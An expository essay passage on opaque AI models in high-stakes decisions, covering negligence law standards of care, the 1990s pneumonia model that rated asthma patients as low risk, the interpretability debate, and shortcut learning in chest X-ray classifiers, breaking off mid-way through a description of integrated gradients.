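# Opaque AI outputs and the standard of care in life-and-death decisions

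## Opaque models and the legal duty of care

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now contribute to life-and-death decisions. Hospitals use them to read scans and warn of infections, police forces use them to estimate whether a violent partner will attack again, and armies use them to propose targets. Most are decision-support systems, meaning that the software recommends or ranks and a person formally decides. That person often cannot find out why the system produced a particular output, and sometimes nobody can, not even the developer. If someone is then harmed, a court or an inquiry may have to judge whether the person who relied on the output took enough care.

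Negligence law developed around professionals who could explain their decisions. A doctor whose diagnosis turns out wrong can tell the court what she saw, what she ruled out and why, and other doctors can say whether they would have done the same. If she followed an AI output, she can give only part of that explanation. How much she can't explain depends on why the model is opaque and what other reasons she had to trust it.

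### Three kinds of opacity

A model is opaque when its users cannot follow how it gets from input to output. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons for this, and most later writing on the subject starts from her list. *Data over dialogue* (2025), an article on medical AI, describes them as follows. Developers may conceal parts of the model, such as the training or test data, from everyone outside the organisation. Users may lack the technical knowledge to understand a model that specialists understand. Or the model may work in a way that does not fit human thinking, because it optimises over a huge number of variables at once and cannot meet what Burrell called "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

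*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that Burrell separated these kinds of opacity in order to match each to its own remedy. The remedy for secrecy is disclosure, since a regulator or a court can order a company to hand over its documents. The remedy for a lack of expertise is training or outside help. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whose similar scheme *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) summarises, notes that judges can call on experts when a system is difficult but not impossible to understand. Neither remedy helps when a model is too complex for anyone to understand, even if the company publishes every number inside it. Chesterman calls this "natural opacity" because it is inherent in the technique.

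Research might reduce this opacity. Researchers can already describe what some parts of some networks respond to, but they are still far from being able to tell a doctor why a particular patient received a particular score. For now, the surest way to avoid the problem is to use an interpretable model wherever one performs well enough. Such a model is simple enough that a person can read how each input changes the output.

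Lack of expertise and sheer complexity are hard to tell apart as causes of opacity. According to *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), some people have all the training needed to understand a model in principle but still cannot do so in practice, because it has too many connections and weights for anyone to work through. The distinction between secrecy and complexity matters more in a lawsuit. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who applies the term "black box" both to models too complex for anyone to understand and to models that are only proprietary. A hospital whose supplier describes a product as a black box therefore needs to ask which kind it is buying, since a contract can address secrecy but not complexity.

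### Why a neural network has no readable rule

Suppose a hospital uses a model that anyone can read. Patients with a chest infection get one point for being over 65, one for low blood pressure and one for confusion, and the hospital admits everyone with two points or more. A doctor can see how each input affected the total. She can also object that a patient with dementia is confused every day, so the point for confusion means little in his case.

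A neural network, the kind of model behind most current medical imaging software and all large language models, also starts from numbers. For an X-ray they are the brightness values of the pixels. In the simplest design, the network feeds these values to a first layer of units. Each unit multiplies every value it receives by a number of its own, called a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and puts the sum through a fixed function. One common function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. In symbols, a unit computes

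f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the x's are the incoming values, the w's the weights, b the constant and f the fixed function. The results of the first layer become the inputs of the second, and so on, until the last layer yields a single number that the software displays as, say, an 83% probability of pneumonia. A layer of 1,000 units that each receive 1,000 values already contains a million weights, and a network stacks many layers.

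A training program sets those weights, starting from random values. It runs the network on an example with a known answer, measures the error, calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce that error, and moves each weight a little in the better direction. It repeats this over thousands or millions of examples. Each final weight has its value because that value, combined with all the others, lowered the total error, not because an engineer knew that blood pressure matters in pneumonia or that a rib can look like a shadow on the lung. A single weight has no fixed meaning that someone could look up, since the effect of changing it depends on the others, and the finished network may contain nothing that corresponds to "one point for confusion".

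The training process is also hard to understand. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) compares it with complex systems in nature, which are hard to study because they are sensitive to their starting conditions, contain feedback and behave differently in different contexts. Training the same network twice on the same data, from different random weights, can produce two models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about a particular patient. This will matter in court because, if one model is wrong about the patient, the other's correct answer does not show that anybody built the first one carelessly.

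### Explanation, understanding and evidence of reliability

People who demand that an AI system be "explainable" may want different things. Philosophers distinguish between asking why a model gave a particular output for a particular input and asking why training left the model with the parameters it has. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* reports that the philosopher Anders Søgaard calls the first problem inference-opacity and the second training-opacity. A doctor treating a patient mostly wants to know why the model gave this output. A regulator may also want to understand the whole model well enough to predict how it will behave on patients it hasn't been tested on.

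Developers often use a separate method to explain an opaque model's output after the fact. The method might, for example, produce a heat map highlighting the part of an image that supposedly mattered most. These explanations can mislead, as tests on chest X-rays have shown. Even an accurate explanation covers only one output and does not show whether the model is right in general.

Evidence that a model is reliable does not require an explanation of how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how the drug works. They had good grounds for doing so, because they could observe what happened to patients who took it. The equivalent for a model is validation, which means measuring its accuracy on cases that its developers did not use to build it. Local validation does this where the model will be used. The philosopher Emily Sullivan similarly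 argues that "link uncertainty", a shortage of evidence connecting a model to the thing it represents, limits what scientists can understand with the model, rather than its complexity as such.

Validation, though, measures a model's performance across a group, so it cannot fully replace scrutiny of the individual case. If a model is right 95 times in 100, a doctor cannot tell from that figure whether her patient is one of the other five. Scrutiny here means any check on an output before someone acts on it, whether of the system, the data that went into it, or the single output against other evidence. A repeat blood test or a second radiologist can expose a wrong output without anyone examining the inside of the model.

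### Measuring accuracy

"Accuracy" can refer to several measures, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the model flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the condition. The false omission rate is the share of unflagged cases that have the condition.

A hypothetical model flags 80% of patients who have a disease and wrongly flags 10% of those who do not. Two hospitals each run it on 1,000 patients. The disease affects 100 of these patients at one hospital and only 10 at the other.

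| | 100 of 1,000 ill | 10 of 1,000 ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 80 | 8 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Ill patients missed | 20 | 2 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 80 of 170, or 47% | 8 of 107, or 7% |
| False omission rate | 20 of 830, or 2.4% | 2 of 893, or 0.2% |

The model is the same in both places and so is its sensitivity. Yet a flag is close to an even bet at one hospital and a false alarm more than nine times in ten at the other. A doctor who knows only the sensitivity from the sales brochure does not know what a flag on her own ward is worth, which is the main argument for local validation. (At the second hospital, software that declared everybody healthy would be right 99% of the time.)

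These figures describe the model alone, but patients receive decisions made by a doctor using the model. People who work with such systems are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, or to miss what the machine did not flag. A radiologist may call a harmless spot a tumour because the software marked it, or miss a real tumour because the software did not. A human decision-maker is therefore a weaker safeguard than the phrase "decision support" suggests, particularly when tired or short of time.

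### What a negligence claim has to prove

Patients who sue over careless treatment usually sue for negligence. The law of war instead requires soldiers who attack to take feasible precautions to protect civilians, meaning the steps practicable in the circumstances. But medical negligence law has the most developed account of how to judge a skilled person who made a defensible mistake.

The claimant must prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm that the breach caused. A doctor's duty to her patient is seldom disputed. Hospitals have their own duties, which in the United States include taking reasonable care to select, install and maintain an AI system and to train the staff who use it, as Duffourc and Gerke explain in *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era* (2024). The system cannot be negligent, because it is not a legal person.

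Most of the argument is about breach, which depends on the standard of care. This is the level of care the law requires of a person in a given role, and causing harm by falling below it is negligent. In many accident cases, a judge can weigh the cost of a precaution against the danger it would have averted. English courts judge doctors mainly by the standards of their profession. Under the test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent in diagnosis or treatment if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other competent doctors would have acted differently. Four decades later, *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* limited this test by allowing courts, in rare cases, to reject professional opinion that is not "capable of withstanding logical analysis".

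The UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) shows how much discretion the standard of care can leave doctors. A cardiologist did not offer anti-inflammatory drugs to Neil McCulloch, aged 39, because he had no pain when she saw him and it was not clear that he had pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. He died four days later. His family argued that she should at least have told him about the drugs. One expert said that doctors usually prescribed them even without pain. Another saw no benefit in doing so, and some risk because of McCulloch's stomach trouble. The trial judge found neither view unreasonable or illogical, and the family lost in every court.

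Advice to patients follows a partly different rule. Since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a recommended treatment and of the reasonable alternatives, even if the profession does not usually disclose them. Professional opinion still determines which alternatives are reasonable. In the UK Supreme Court's example, a doctor who rules out six of ten possible treatments with the support of responsible colleagues has to discuss only the other four.

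American courts have traditionally compared a doctor with competent colleagues in the same field, often using customary practice as the measure. The American Law Institute, a private body whose "restatements" of the law influence state courts without binding them, has now moved away from custom to a standard of "the care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent among similar medical providers". Customary practice becomes evidence of that standard, and an approach that only a respectable minority accepts can still meet it. Nikolic, in *Regarded as Competent* (2026), finds that the Institute's commentary does not make clear what happens when a respectable group goes on accepting a practice after good evidence has accumulated against it. Nikolic is writing about medicine in general, but the same question could easily arise if hospitals quickly adopted an AI tool and a careful validation study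 later found that it performed badly.

### Where opacity makes proof harder

All these tests depend on other doctors being able to assess the defendant's judgement. *The Consequences of the AI Act and Proposed AI Liability Directive* (2024) examines how *Bolam* applies when part of that judgement came from a machine. When a tool is new, there may be no settled practice to compare the doctor's with. Once it is widespread, a doctor who declines to use it may have to justify that choice. Doctors are also at risk between these two stages, since a clinician may be liable for following a wrong recommendation and also for rejecting a right one, as *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning from October 2026, observes. Surgeons face the same risk. According to *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper of June 2026, the surgeon at present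 is clearly responsible for every decision made in delivering care.

*Bolitho* raises a different problem, because a court cannot logically analyse how a neural network reached its output if no expert can explain it. The court can still examine the decision to trust the output, by asking whether anyone had validated the model on similar patients, whether the doctor knew how often its flags are wrong, and whether anything in the patient's notes contradicted the output. On this reading, a court can still review the doctor's conduct when the model is opaque, but the argument shifts from the model's reasons to evidence of its reliability and scrutiny of the single case. No English court has yet settled whether this reading is right.

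Causation may be the hardest element. In English law, a claimant must ordinarily show that the injury would not have happened but for the breach, though in some difficult cases it is enough that the breach materially contributed to the injury. American claimants must also show that the injury was a sufficiently direct result, which most courts take to mean a foreseeable one. Suppose a developer trained a model on too few images of older women, and the model then missed a tumour in a woman of 80. To show that the omission mattered, her lawyers would need to know what a better-trained model would have displayed for her scan. They might have to train one to find out, and it would differ from the original in other respects too. In a claim against her doctor, they would need to know what the doctor would have concluded without seeing the output. Duffourc and Gerke conclude that it is not always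 possible to connect a harmful output to anything a legally responsible party did. They see this danger mainly where the model worked as designed and its manufacturer had complied with the safety rules.

In most American states, the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", offers some relief by allowing a jury to infer a breach that the patient cannot pinpoint. The injury must be of a kind that does not normally happen without negligence, the patient must not have contributed to it, and the provider must have had exclusive control of its cause and be better placed than the patient to explain it. Opaque AI fits these conditions poorly because even a good model makes some errors when everyone has been careful, a hospital that rents software may not have exclusive control of it, and neither the hospital nor the supplier may be able to explain the output any better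 than the patient can.

Harm itself is the element that opacity affects least. A late diagnosis does the same damage whoever or whatever caused it.

Few court rulings had directly addressed reliance on machine learning by December 2026, so most statements about how judges will treat it, including those made here, extend general principles to new facts. *Augmentation or erosion* cites a report from September 2026 that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the National Health Service in England, had received its first claims in which AI was a possible factor. In July a Florida man, Scott Winters, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice had delayed his emergency treatment for a blood clot in the lung, as The News International reported in *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026). Winters consulted the software himself,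 so his suit may have little bearing on doctors who rely on it. Bettelheim and Owens report in *Docs' AI angst* (2026) that the American Medical Association called in November for legislation to shield physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. The association wants hospitals and insurers that require the use of a particular product to be held responsible for its harmful errors.

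## A pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

In the mid-1990s, researchers from several institutions tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to hospitalize. They planned to estimate each patient's risk of dying, admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Home treatment is cheaper, and it is also safer for low-risk patients because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997) compared eight models, each trained on the records of 9,847 patients and tested on 4,352 others. About one in nine of these patients died.

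Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues explained the decision and reanalysed one of the project's datasets. The case has since become a standard example in arguments about opaque medical AI.

### Why asthma looked protective

One method in the project produced readable if-then rules. According to one of these rules, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Doctors know that the opposite is true, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment there was effective enough to bring their death rate below average.

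Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die in intensive care and 20% would die at home (both figures are hypothetical). The records show only the 5% death rate, because hospitals hardly ever sent such patients home. A model trained on the records therefore rates asthma patients as lower risk than the average patient, whose risk of death is about 11%. If a hospital then used the model for triage, it would send asthma patients home, and four times as many would die as before. Caruana (2017) said in a talk that a "low risk" patient would be given antibiotics and told to call the doctor if he did not feel better. The model estimated the risk of death with the usual treatment, but the triage decision depended on the risk without it.

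The researchers inferred that the neural networks had learned the asthma rule because a cruder method had found it in the same kind of data, but nobody saw the rule inside a network. They knew several ways to repair it, such as removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without asthma patients. They were more concerned about similar errors they did not know of. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received unusually aggressive treatment, and a network might have learned from this that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers instead chose logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a single weight. It had made the same mistake about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one negative weight to zero or a positive number.

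A later study from the project, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), still stressed the importance of finding models with the highest possible predictive performance. But American guidelines came to prefer a readable tool for the admission decision. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (Fine, Auble and colleagues, 1997) derived it from 14,199 hospital patients. The rule sorts people into five classes by their risk of dying within 30 days, and *Hospital Admission Patterns in Adult Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* reports that it recommends home treatment for the lowest two. Asthma is not on the list of coexisting illnesses that *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* gives for the rule, so a history of asthma does not itself change a patient's score.

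### A model with one curve per input

Caruana and colleagues wanted a model as accurate as the opaque ones in which a doctor could still find and fix an error like the asthma rule. They used a generalized additive model, which has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ).

Here y is the outcome (1 if the patient died, 0 if not), and E[y] is its expected value, which is the probability of death. Each xⱼ is one input, such as age or temperature, and each fⱼ is a curve showing how much each value of that input adds to or subtracts from the patient's risk score. β₀ is the baseline, and g converts a probability p into log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so that the contributions can be added up. Logistic regression requires every fⱼ to be a straight line, whereas an additive model can learn from the data that risk is flat up to age 50 and climbs steeply after 66.

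The calculation of a patient's risk starts from a baseline of about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% chance of dying. An age of 86 adds 0.35, and a very low diastolic blood pressure can add 1. If everything else contributes zero, the total is −0.85, or a risk of 30%. If the patient also has asthma and the asthma curve subtracts 0.3 (a made-up figure), the risk falls to 24%. A doctor who finds this absurd can delete the curve, which returns the risk to 30%, or redraw it to add 0.3, which raises the risk to 37%. Every curve averages zero across all patients, so deleting one does not shift the predictions up or down overall.

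However, the doctor cannot work out from the records how high to redraw the curve, because they contain almost no information about asthma patients who stayed at home. She has to rely on medical knowledge from other sources.

Their final model also contained ten curves for pairs of inputs, such as age combined with cancer, which a reader can view as small heat maps. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate curve led them to discover that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, apparently because staff had entered every normal or unmeasured rate that way. Risk also jumped slightly at age 67, perhaps because people of that age had just retired and changed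 their insurance, but the curve could not confirm this. Being able to read the model helped the researchers decide what to investigate in the data, but they needed other evidence to explain what they found.

### What readability cost in accuracy

The study compared models by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The second task in the table was to predict from almost 4,000 inputs which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days of discharge.

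| Model | Readable | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | no | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | no | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairs scored highest on pneumonia and practically tied for highest on readmission. The comparison did not include a neural network. In the 1990s, neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia dataset, which would put them roughly level with the additive models. On another of the project's datasets, their lead over logistic regression was much larger, 0.86 against 0.77, and Caruana and colleagues did not report whether an additive model could have closed that gap. Additive models also vary in how easy they are to read. The readmission model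 had more than 4,000 terms, so a doctor would look only at the few that mattered most for her patient, such as 19 hospital stays in the past year.

These figures don't measure how safe a model would be for triage. The asthma patients in the test data had also gone to intensive care and mostly survived, so correcting the asthma curve would probably have lowered the AUC slightly, even though it would have made the model safer.

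### Rudin's argument against black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) draws on cases like this one to argue that a necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth. When the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure, Rudin argues, complex and simple methods often perform about equally well after careful data preparation. Interpretability can even improve accuracy, because people who understand a model can find and fix mistakes in the data. Rudin saw this in a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, where the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while understanding the results and reprocessing the data improved it significantly.

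Rudin also rejects the usual compromise of adding after-the-fact explanations to an opaque model. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary, and if it matches only 90% of the time, the user does not know which explanations are wrong.

Another of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs, but on data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules based on age, sex and earlier offences were about as accurate. The example shows that a secret commercial model may be no more accurate than a few simple rules. It is weak evidence about neural networks, because COMPAS is secret rather than complex. Rudin notes that its documentation suggests people could read the model if the company published it.

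Rudin considers a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey by Rudin and colleagues, finds no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but concedes that a model almost always loses some accuracy when it is made very small.

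### London's reply

The philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors should judge an AI system by its proven accuracy and reliability. In their 2025 review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, published in *BMC Medical Informatics and Decision Making*, Blackman and Veerapen treat London as the leading figure on one side of the debate over explainability. They place Luciano Floridi, who wants explainability to become a fifth principle of biomedical ethics, on the other side.

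London points out that doctors understand few of the causes they deal with. They prescribe lithium to stabilise patients' moods without knowing why it works, and they once prescribed aspirin the same way. Plausible explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because their theory of the disease implied that this would prevent recurrence, until trials proved the theory false. A less accurate test misses more disease, so London thinks a blanket preference for simpler models is dangerous to patients. The phrase "lethal prejudice", from this side of the debate, has caught on, and *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* is a reply to it. That paper argues that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, whose extra accuracy doesn't help patients if clinicians leave it unused.

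In the asthma case, London says that the model was not biased if it was meant to predict who would die under standard care, because asthma patients did die less often. The mistake would have been to use that prediction for a different purpose. Given data on each patient's treatment, even a simple system would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. This account of the error seems right. But somebody had to notice the mismatch between the data and the decision before a patient went home, and in the 1990s people noticed it because one of the models was readable.

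### Whether testing would have caught the error

The project validated its models, but this could not reveal the problem. Local validation on another hospital's past records would probably have missed it too, because that hospital's doctors would also have sent asthma patients to intensive care. Running the model in the background while doctors treated patients as usual would probably have missed it for the same reason.

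To find the error, researchers would have had to follow patients who went home. *Validating hospital admission criteria for decision support in pneumonia* (Jones, Jones and colleagues, 2014) reports how many patients whom doctors sent home from seven emergency departments in Utah were in hospital within a week or dead within 30 days. Even this measure covers only patients whom doctors chose to send home, and those with asthma probably had mild cases.

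A randomised trial in which the model's advice determined who went home could have exposed the error, but only if its designers looked at asthma patients separately. If the model decided for 1,000 patients, 50 of them with asthma, sending those 50 home would cause seven or eight extra deaths at the hypothetical death rates of 5% and 20% used earlier. Around 110 of the 1,000 would be expected to die anyway, and chance alone can easily move that total by ten. A trial that reported only overall deaths could miss the harm, or even show a benefit if the model did slightly better for everyone else. A trial also detects such an error through the harm it does to patients, whereas a doctor reading the asthma curve can find it before anyone is harmed.

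The comparison with drugs is therefore weaker than it first appears. Regulators accept a drug with an unknown mechanism because researchers have tested it in trials, giving it to some patients and not to others. The pneumonia networks had passed no such test. They had only predicted outcomes for patients whom doctors had already treated, so by the standard applied to lithium they were not ready for use either.

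Critics in Blackman and Veerapen's review point to other differences between drugs and models. Doctors often assume that a drug's effect in a trial will carry over to ordinary practice, but a model can fail at another hospital in the same city. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists in development, then could not grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. A doctor prescribing lithium also knows which facts about the patient she is relying on, and can decide against the drug if he is unlike the people in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can also compare him with the patients in a model's training data. That would alert her if the data contained too few people of his age or ethnicity. It would not have helped an asthma patient in the 1990s, because the data included people like him and the problem was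 how hospitals had treated them. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, a paper from December 2025, calls the drug analogy misguided because medicine lets only specialists operate radiography machines, since someone has to understand how a complex tool can fail.

### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Blackman and Veerapen examined 34 publications from six years and found no consensus and no trend towards one. They conclude that the arguments so far do not show that explainability is necessary where a clinician weighs the output along with other evidence, though they find the case against black boxes that decide on their own compelling. They also offer a mathematical argument against Rudin. Explainable algorithms are a subset of all algorithms, so requiring explainability can never improve the best achievable performance. This is true, but the best explainable algorithm may perform just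 as well as the best algorithm overall. The argument also concerns the best algorithm that could exist, whereas a hospital chooses among models trained on limited data. Restricting those models can improve them by stopping them from fitting chance patterns in the data.

In other recent work, the answer depends on the decision. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, a review from April 2025, contrasts a "Validation View" with an "Explanation View" and suggests that explanations are needed more in some clinical contexts than in others. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (June 2026) considers AI predictions that further treatment would be pointless. Families often dispute decisions to stop treatment because nobody has told them the real reason, so an opaque prediction is poorly suited to these cases, though greater accuracy might partly compensate.

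An English court applying *Bolam* would probably find responsible professional opinion both for and against using an opaque model, so choosing one would not in itself be negligent. A hospital that relied on a high AUC would have a weaker defence if the test had measured something other than what the hospital was deciding. That is a flaw in logic, which a court can examine under *Bolitho*.

How much accuracy a hospital gives up by using an interpretable model also depends on the kind of data. For tables of named quantities, interpretable models remain competitive. Microsoft Research's Explainable Boosting Machine, a modern additive model, is about as accurate as leading black boxes, according to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025). *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) reports an additive neural network that performs comparably to its opaque counterpart. *XNNTab* (2025) presents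 another readable network, which matched XGBoost, a popular black-box method, on two datasets and fell slightly short on three. Readable versions are also starting to appear of "foundation models" for tables, which developers train in advance on many datasets. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes one, GAMformer, that produces all the curves of an additive model in a single step.

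No single interpretable method is best for every hospital. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. When the task was to predict a quantity, Explainable Boosting Machines and a method that searches for formulas usually performed best. When the task was to sort cases into two groups, such as patients who will die and patients who will survive, the ranking changed from dataset to dataset in ways the researchers could not predict. The study compared these methods only with one another, so it does not measure what a hospital would gain from using a black-box model.

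Opaque models have had a clear lead in working with images. Rudin acknowledged the large gains from deep learning in computer vision, but maintained that designers could build some interpretability into such models without losing accuracy. In an interview with The Edge Malaysia (2021), a researcher named Evgeniou called black boxes "by far the best AI model in terms of accuracy in medical imaging". *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* similarly says that inherently explainable algorithms cannot adequately model many real problems. An additive model needs inputs that mean the same thing every time, such as a temperature of 41°C. The brightness of one pixel has no such fixed meaning, and neither does a word whose sense depends on the rest of the sentence. The pneumonia data included X-ray findings such as a collapsed lung, but someone had already read the image and recorded the finding.

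## Chest X-ray classifiers and the limits of explanation methods

Developers of software that reads X-rays directly from the pixels almost always use a neural network, often with a heat map to explain each output. Researchers now often test these explanations on chest X-rays. Hospitals have published hundreds of thousands of these images, and researchers found early on that a network could score very well on them while using the wrong parts of the picture.

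### Networks that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from the clinical centre of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a US government research hospital, and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They tested each network on new patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data and on patients from other hospitals, including a group in Indiana. The table gives each network's AUC, the ranking measure from the pneumonia study.

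| Training data | Same hospitals | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |

Every network did worse away from home, although for the two single-hospital networks the loss in Indiana was small enough to be chance. (The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia.)

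The network trained on data from both hospitals got most of its large lead from telling the hospitals apart. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at the NIH. A program that ignored the images and rated every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would have scored 0.861. Knowing the hospital doesn't help rank patients within a single hospital, and there the combined network scored 0.805 and 0.733, about the same as the networks trained on only one hospital's data.

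Zech and colleagues then tested how easily a network can identify the hospital an X-ray came from. The network they trained for this recognised 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images. It used a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. Another network separated Mount Sinai's emergency patients from its ward patients without error. The two departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand.

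A further experiment used training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When 5% of the patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. A developer who saw only the scores from the two training hospitals would have picked the network that did worse in Indiana.

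Researchers call this shortcut learning. The network relies on something that accompanies the disease in the training data but is not part of it. When Zech and colleagues set the combined network to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases, 27.9% of the patients it flagged in the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai test had pneumonia. In Indiana the figure was 1.3%. Since 1.0% of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, a flag there barely raised the probability that a patient had it.

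### COVID-19 detectors and the swapped marker

Two years later the pandemic produced a more extreme case. Several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, and most had taken their positive images from one collection and negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset with 408 COVID-19 images, which other researchers had gathered from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding" in an article by the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school. A network trained on such data can get every answer right by recognising the collection, without learning anything about the disease.

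DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on a second dataset, whose images all came from the region around Valencia in Spain, and tested each network on the other dataset. They report that the AUC fell from 0.992 on images from the training dataset to 0.76 on images from the other for one set of networks, and from 0.995 to 0.70 for the other set. Since guessing scores 0.5, the networks lost roughly half or more of their advantage over guessing. Simpler networks showed the same gap, so model complexity did not explain it.

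Heat maps suggested what had gone wrong. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they frequently highlighted the left-right markers, as well as the edges of the image and the diaphragm. To test whether the markers affected the output, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image and ran the network again. For the negative image, the log odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which raised the estimated probability from about one in a million to about one in two. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, which changed the output far less.

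DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing at another hospital will not catch every shortcut. A network can work out a patient's sex from an X-ray almost anywhere, so if more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a network that relies partly on detecting men will pass. Zech and colleagues give an example closer to the asthma problem in the pneumonia data. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show the tube. A network that had learned to find tubes could do well at many hospitals and still miss a collapsed lung in an untreated patient who has just arrived in the emergency department.

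DeGrave thought that doctors rarely or never used the COVID-19 models in practice, partly because they had a laboratory test. But *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, which presents software for cleaning up chest X-ray datasets, notes that shortcut learning also affects models for other diseases and that adding more data does not necessarily fix it.

### How a gradient heat map is computed

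The simplest heat map uses the same calculation as training, but applies it to the pixels instead of the weights. The software runs an X-ray through the finished network and records the score S for, say, pneumonia. With the weights fixed, it then calculates the derivative ∂S/∂xᵢ for every pixel xᵢ, which is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. To do this, it works backwards from the score through the layers, multiplying by the weights. It then drops the minus signs and gives the pixels with the largest values the strongest colours.

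Take a network with two pixels and one unit, whose score is

S = 3 × max(0, 2x₁ − x₂).

If x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is 0.4, the unit's sum is 0.8 and the score is 2.4. The derivatives are 6 and −3, so the first pixel gets twice as much colour as the second. If x₁ is 0.2 and x₂ is 0.6, the sum is −0.2, which the unit turns into zero. A slight change to either pixel leaves the score at zero, so both derivatives are zero and the map is blank. The map doesn't show that these two pixel values produced the zero score, because a gradient only describes how the score would respond to a tiny change.

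Integrated gradients, a popular refinement, start from a baseline image x̄ such as a black square and turn it gradually into the real one. The software averages each pixel's derivative along the way and multiplies it by the pixel's total change:

(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα.

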